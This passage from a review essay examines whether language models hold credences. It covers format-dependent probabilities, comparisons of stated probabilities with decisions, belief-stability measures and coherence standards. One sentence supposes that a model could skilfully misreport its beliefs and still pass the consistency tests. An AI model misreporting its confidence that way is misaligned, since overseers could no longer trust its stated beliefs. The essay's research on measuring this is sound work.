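Smolin and Wilder estimated a and b from one group of cases. For each new case, they inferred the hidden number z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. With the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time and explained 60 to 90% of their variation. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions, which counts against the idea that different prompts draw on different beliefs.

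One objection to averaging measurements is that their errors are systematic. Averaging reduces random errors, but not a bias shared by all the measurements in one format. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found a lasting gap between the confidence implied by token probabilities and the confidence models state, with stated confidence being less reliable.

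The reply is that a known bias can be corrected. Estimating a and b for each prompt makes this correction but also makes a good fit easier to get, so Smolin and Wilder ran a harder test. They described equivalent decisions as probability thresholds, as costs of mistakes and as bets, estimated shared values of a and b from two of these framings, and predicted decisions in the third. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but not for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder also found that stated probabilities measure z fairly well in capable models, so the gap that Steyvers and Peters describe may be smaller in those models.

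This evidence does not cover the effect of adding answers, because every event had only two outcomes. When Rajput and colleagues added an option to Jev's list, the odds moved in different directions on different texts, so no fixed correction for the format could remove such shifts.

#### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

If a model's stated probability is its real credence, it should account for what the model does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They used 200 patient descriptions for each of four tasks and repeated the questions five times.

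Their first test is whether the decision carries information about the patient that the stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model states 30% for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the condition in 40 of them. If 45% of those 40 have it, but only 20% of the other 60 do, the 30% is right on average, but it misses the difference in risk between the patients the model diagnoses and those it doesn't.

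All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, so the stated probabilities were incomplete in every case, though the amount of missing information varied. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5 to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5. For DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT-5 setting with minimal reasoning, the average reduction was not clearly different from zero.

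The second test checks whether choices shift towards the diagnosis as the stated probability rises, and it assumes nothing about how the model weighs different mistakes. Choices clearly shifted this way in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one. The results for the other six were compatible with either no shift or a shift towards the diagnosis.

Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its results are indistinguishable from those of a nearly rational agent that holds the stated belief. But a model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could also pass.

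They also checked coherence by revealing one more fact about the patient. If a model gives a 40% chance that a patient smokes, and would give a 50% chance of disease to a smoker and 10% to a non-smoker, then before learning whether the patient smokes it should give a 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% chance of disease. The models' probabilities were typically much further from meeting this requirement than those of a statistical model trained on the real frequencies. Models that did well on the decision tests were not reliably more coherent. A model's stated probabilities can therefore guide its decisions even if they are inconsistent with each other.

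### Credences relative to the alternatives

Some conflicts disappear once the researcher states what each number is conditional on. For example, Maya's answers to different lists all came from one set of credences. Contrastivism and question-sensitivity apply the same idea to knowledge and full belief.

However, real models also change the ratios between answers, which cannot happen if the answers express conditional credences from a single set. Jev's odds changed even when the added option was an unrelated label.

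A defender of the model's coherence can answer that the list of alternatives was evidence, or that it reminded the model of something. But if hidden evidence could explain every shift, researchers could never detect incoherence. They should therefore state before the experiment which options could be informative and in which direction. With that restriction, relativity to alternatives explains many differences in the size of a probability but few of the measured changes in odds.

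### Methods that may not measure credences

Keeling and Street take the more sceptical view that attributions of credence to language models may be generally false even if the models have credences. They start by arguing that researchers mean these attributions literally. Developers who want honest models care whether they are measuring a model's confidence or only getting well-calibrated numbers from it, because a model could produce such numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person.

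Keeling and Street then ask whether the credences exist. The most promising argument that they do is that credences best explain some ability of the model, such as finding its way through a simulated environment described in text. Keeling and Street find this plausible but inconclusive, since a model might do the task using statistical patterns in language. They don't think truth probes settle the question either, because a probe could also predict truth from a desire-like state whose strength happened to correlate with truth.

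Keeling and Street argue that each method depends on something other than the model's credence. A stated confidence is one random draw from the replies the model could have given, so it may differ next time. Repeating the question gives a distribution of replies, but the researcher's settings shape it. In *top-p sampling*, for example, the software draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds p. With p near zero, almost any model will look consistent and therefore confident. Setting both p and the temperature to 1 removes the distortion but doesn't explain why the share of replies should match a credence. Using token probabilities avoids sampling, but they rejected every rule they examined for converting those probabilities into credences.

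Smolin and Wilder's results raise the natural objection. A measurement can be informative before anyone understands how it works, and a number that predicts a dozen other answers evidently measures something.

The sceptic's reply depends on what a credence is. Keeling and Street take the researchers' claims to be about mental states that cause behaviour, whereas a fitted z could be just a number that an observer constructs to summarise choices. Someone content with such a summary can accept Smolin and Wilder's evidence. To identify a cause, researchers need to find a state inside the model and show that changing it changes the answers.

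### Dispositions without a single belief

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses the term superficialism for the view that what a system believes depends on stable patterns in its behaviour, not on its internal design. The model trained on the inverse-cube law followed one pattern in physics problems and another when it compared two descriptions of the world. On this view, there may be no fact beyond these patterns about which law it believes.

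*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) examines such patterns in choices between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Freedman and Toni tested four small or medium-sized models, each in two settings, on drugs, public policies and software. They measured what matters to a choice, not credences, so their results bear only indirectly on belief in facts.

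For every model and theme, they fitted the choices on 400 problems with

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ β_f × d_f, summing over the attributes f

where d_f is A's advantage on an attribute, in levels, and β_f is the attribute's weight. Suppose safety has a weight of 1.2 and efficacy 0.9, β₀ is zero, and A is one level better on safety but two levels worse on efficacy. The total is 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.35, and efficacy is the attribute that drives the choice of B.

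On 100 new problems, the fitted weights predicted 80% of the models' choices, but the attribute that a model named as most important matched the one with the largest weight only 61% of the time. In some mismatches, the two attributes were close in importance. In three further experiments, Freedman and Toni took the 314 cases where the named attribute differed from the one identified by the weights, and removed each from the prompt in turn. Removing the attribute identified by the weights changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the named attribute. The weights therefore explained the models' choices better than the models' own accounts did. Freedman and Toni credit the models with only a weak form of belief that is local to the decision.

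Beliefs are useful to attribute because they predict what someone will do in a new situation. A disposition tied to one format can predict too, though over a narrower range. For example, "It chooses Sydney from lists without Canberra" is a testable claim about future lists. This answers the objection that a separate disposition for every format explains nothing because any set of answers would fit. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the cautious description in terms of dispositions suits weaker models better than the strongest ones, at least for events with two outcomes.

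### Four standards for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein treat belief in a language model as a matter of degree and set out four standards that an internal state can meet more or less fully. They examine internal states because the usual ways of measuring people's credences don't work on language models. A researcher can offer a person a dollar for a correct bet, but a language model cannot collect the money and may not be motivated by it.

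*Accuracy* requires the state to be mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs, since true beliefs are supposed to explain its success. It is unclear which subjects those are when the model's success depends on the question format. GPT-4o answered about twice as many SimpleQA questions correctly when it was given answer options, so a researcher who selects test questions by multiple-choice performance will expect true beliefs on some questions that the model gets wrong without options.

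*Coherence* requires scores to follow the rules of probability and logic and to be the same for equivalent sentences. The state must also extend to combinations, so a method that measures belief in two claims should also work on "both are true". Format dependence reduces coherence when the options describe the same possibilities and provide no evidence, but not when the question differs between formats.

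Herrmann and Levinstein's *uniformity* standard requires one method of decoding to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. The reason for the standard applies to formats too. If a probe needs one direction for statements and another for lettered options, a researcher can't use it to find out what the model believes in a format for which it hasn't been calibrated. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in work by Marks and Tegmark, where the direction that separated true from false differed between positive and negated statements about cities.

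*Use* requires the model to draw on the state when it produces text. Suppose researchers alter the activations that seem to represent "Canberra is the capital". If the model's answer changes in a multiple-choice question but not in free text, the state plays the role of a belief only in the multiple-choice format. Most interventions have tested a single format, so whether such states play this role across formats is largely an open question. Yamin and colleagues' tests can be seen as checking for use without examining the model's internals.

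Herrmann and Levinstein think it would not be very useful to describe a model as having beliefs if none of its states met these standards reasonably well.

### Which models ought to be coherent

An incoherent set of answers is a fault only in something that ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish irrational things, which violate standards of rationality that apply to them, from arational things, such as toasters, to which those standards don't apply.

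They argue that a model trained only to predict text belongs with the toaster. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas imagining something false is no mistake. The internal states of a purely pretrained model are defective only if they predict the text badly. Since the text comes from people who contradict one another, good predictions may require incoherent states. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give these states the new function of being true, and then coherence matters. (Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a gap here, because human raters reward what they believe to be true.)

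For models that aim at truth, the reasoning relies on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. It uses the Brier score, the sum of the credences' squared distances from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. The invented model's yes/no credences were 0.80 in Canberra and 0.35 in Sydney. Lowering each by 0.075 gives 0.725 and 0.275, which are coherent and score better whatever the capital is.

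| Capital | Score of 0.80 and 0.35 | Score of 0.725 and 0.275 |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.163 | 0.151 |
| Sydney | 1.063 | 1.051 |
| Another city | 0.763 | 0.601 |

Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every case. So if a model's credences are meant to be accurate, there is a reason for them to be coherent even if nobody will ever bet against the model.

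Their definition of a model's credence, assent divided by assent plus dissent, also resolves some conflicts by counting the yes/no figure as the credence and a share from a list as something else. One reason for this choice is that a researcher can ask "Is it the case that p?" about any proposition. The definition doesn't require coherence, so a model can fail the test of whether its credences in a claim and its negation sum to one. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities failed it badly.

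The distinction also changes how to interpret some earlier results. In Rajput and colleagues' comparison, the odds shifted most for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a pretrained model. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, that shift is not a failure of rationality. Even in a model trained for truthfulness, incoherence could come from contradictory text in its pretraining data. To separate the causes, Hase and colleagues trained a new model on partly synthetic text whose coherence they controlled. The model's probabilities seemed to reflect how incoherent the text was.

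### Grading a belief by its stability

Two claims can have the same credence but differ in how easily other information changes it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes the claim about Norway less secure.

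They define the stability of a believed claim P as

stability = (number of statements x with P(P given x) > t) / (number of statements x)

where x runs over the other statements in the test set that the model doesn't disbelieve. To find these, they used Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-label probe and kept every statement it classed as "true" or "neither". The threshold t is the lowest "true" score among the statements that the probe classed as believed. They estimated the conditional probability by probing the sentence "Given x, P." If the model doesn't disbelieve 50 other statements, and P stays above the threshold given 40 of them, its stability is 0.80.

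Dies and colleagues measured 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Average stability was typically about 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The credence in a claim predicted less than half of the variation in its stability. They also paired claims with similar credences and challenged the model three times in conversation. Support for the less stable claim moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The evidence within individual combinations was weaker: the confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 and entirely below zero in one.

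The absolute figures mean little on their own, because a second way of estimating the conditional probabilities pushed most of them towards 1, though it ranked the claims similarly. Stability also depends on the choice of alternatives. Adding 50 irrelevant statements that leave P above the threshold would raise the 0.80 in the example to 0.90 without any change in the model. Because every statement counts equally, a claim that falls below the threshold only when the model considers the truth could still score 0.98 in a set of 50. To explain a conflict between two formats, a researcher needs to know which statements push the claim below the threshold as well as how many.

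### One conflict under all four readings

Suppose a model picks Sydney as Australia's capital from a list of Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, but picks Canberra when a researcher adds it to the list. When asked the question without any options, the model writes "Sydney".

If each reply names the city in which the model has the highest credence, and the lists give it no evidence about the answer, no single credence distribution fits all three replies. The model must have more credence in Canberra than in Sydney to choose Canberra from the longer list, but more in Sydney than in Canberra to answer Sydney in free text. Its choice from the shorter list is compatible with either reply, since it requires only more credence in Sydney than in Melbourne or Perth.

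Relaxing either assumption makes a single distribution possible. A free-text reply is a string, so suppose the model's credences are 0.55 in Canberra, 0.40 in Sydney, 0.03 in Melbourne and 0.02 in Perth. It favours Canberra. But if it divides the 0.55 between "Canberra" at 0.30 and "It's Canberra" at 0.25, and puts all of the 0.40 on "Sydney", then "Sydney" is the most probable reply. The shorter list gives Sydney 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89, and the longer one gives Canberra 0.55. All three answers follow. (If the researcher sampled only one reply, "Sydney" would be unsurprising anyway, with a 40% chance.)

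The longer list could also be evidence about the answer. Suppose the model starts with credences of 0.50 in Sydney, 0.40 in Canberra, 0.06 in Melbourne and 0.04 in Perth, and considers the longer list twice as likely if the answer is Canberra as if it is any other city. Its credence in Canberra then rises to 0.80 / 1.40 = 0.57. Here the model favoured Sydney before it saw the list, whereas in the previous case it never did.

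The four readings explain the conflict differently:

- With one credence measured with error, the model's credences in Canberra and Sydney are probably close, and the free-text format or the longer list tipped the answer.
- With credences relative to alternatives, the model favours Sydney over Melbourne and Perth, and Canberra over Sydney. In free text it answered from the cities it had considered, and Canberra wasn't among them.
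- If the methods don't measure credences, "Sydney" may only reflect how often the two cities appear in similar sentences, and none of the answers supports an attribution.
- If there are only dispositions, the model tends to choose Canberra from lists and to write "Sydney" in free text, and asking which one it really believes is a mistake.

The three answers leave one combination of format and alternatives untested.

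| Format | Canberra not mentioned | Canberra mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| List of options | Sydney | Canberra |
| Free text | Sydney | ? |

The further question should therefore be free-text and mention all four cities, such as "I have seen Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth each called the capital of Australia. Which city is it?" The researcher should ask both this question and the original free-text question many times in separate conversations, requesting only the city's name. Replies should then be grouped by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer are counted together.

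If the model now usually answers "Canberra", its answer depends on the alternatives in both formats, as relativity to alternatives predicts. A control that mentions Ballarat instead of Canberra would show whether the model just accepts any new city. If the model still usually answers "Sydney" when the question mentions Canberra, the format matters even when the alternatives are the same, so relativity to alternatives can't explain the conflict. If both free-text questions produce a similar mixture of the two cities, the simplest explanation is a single credence near the middle.

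A firm answer of "Sydney" would leave three readings, and the model's decisions can help to separate them. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a suitable design. The model gives a probability five times in conversations that mention no decision, and the replies are averaged. It also faces several kinds of decision built around one threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, the model might choose between a sure 100 and a payment of 400 if the event happens, or decide whether to pay a premium of 100 for insurance that pays 400 if it happens. Someone who cares only about the expected amount should take the uncertain payment and buy the insurance whenever their credence is above 0.25.

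If a single probability for Sydney predicts both these decisions and the answers to the lists, the model has something that works like a single credence, and the free-text answers mismeasured it. If no single probability does, behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish a model that has only dispositions from one that has a credence these methods miss. Distinguishing them would require finding an internal state that, when altered, changes the answers in every format.

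### What to report, and what to test first

A report of a model's confidence should name the option set, the format and the readout. For the invented model, it might read: "Offered Canberra and Sydney as lettered options, the model gave Canberra 0.75 of the first-token probability on the two letters, which together received 0.96." A free-text result needs the sampling temperature and the rule for grouping replies as well, and a probe result needs the false statements used in training. Calling any of these numbers the model's credence, without qualification, requires three further tests:

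1. *Preserved odds.* Add options that overlap with nothing on the list and carry no evidence. The odds between the original answers should stay the same, apart from the noise between repeated calls and after averaging over order and labels.
2. *Duplicates.* Add a second wording of one answer. The two wordings together should get what the first had alone.
3. *Totals.* Ask about each answer separately, and about its negation. A claim and its negation should sum to one, and so should a full set of exclusive answers. Rescaling the numbers before this test would hide the result.

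The invented model passes the first test but fails the third, because the probabilities from its separate yes/no answers add up to more than one. The researcher can still report 0.75 as a share between two options, but has no good reason to call 0.80 the model's credence in Canberra.

Passing all three tests is necessary but not enough, because an even split over the distinct answers would also pass. The researcher also needs to show that the numbers are accurate on facts the model should know and that they predict its decisions. If the numbers fail the tests, reporting the figure for each format with its option set is more accurate than averaging them.
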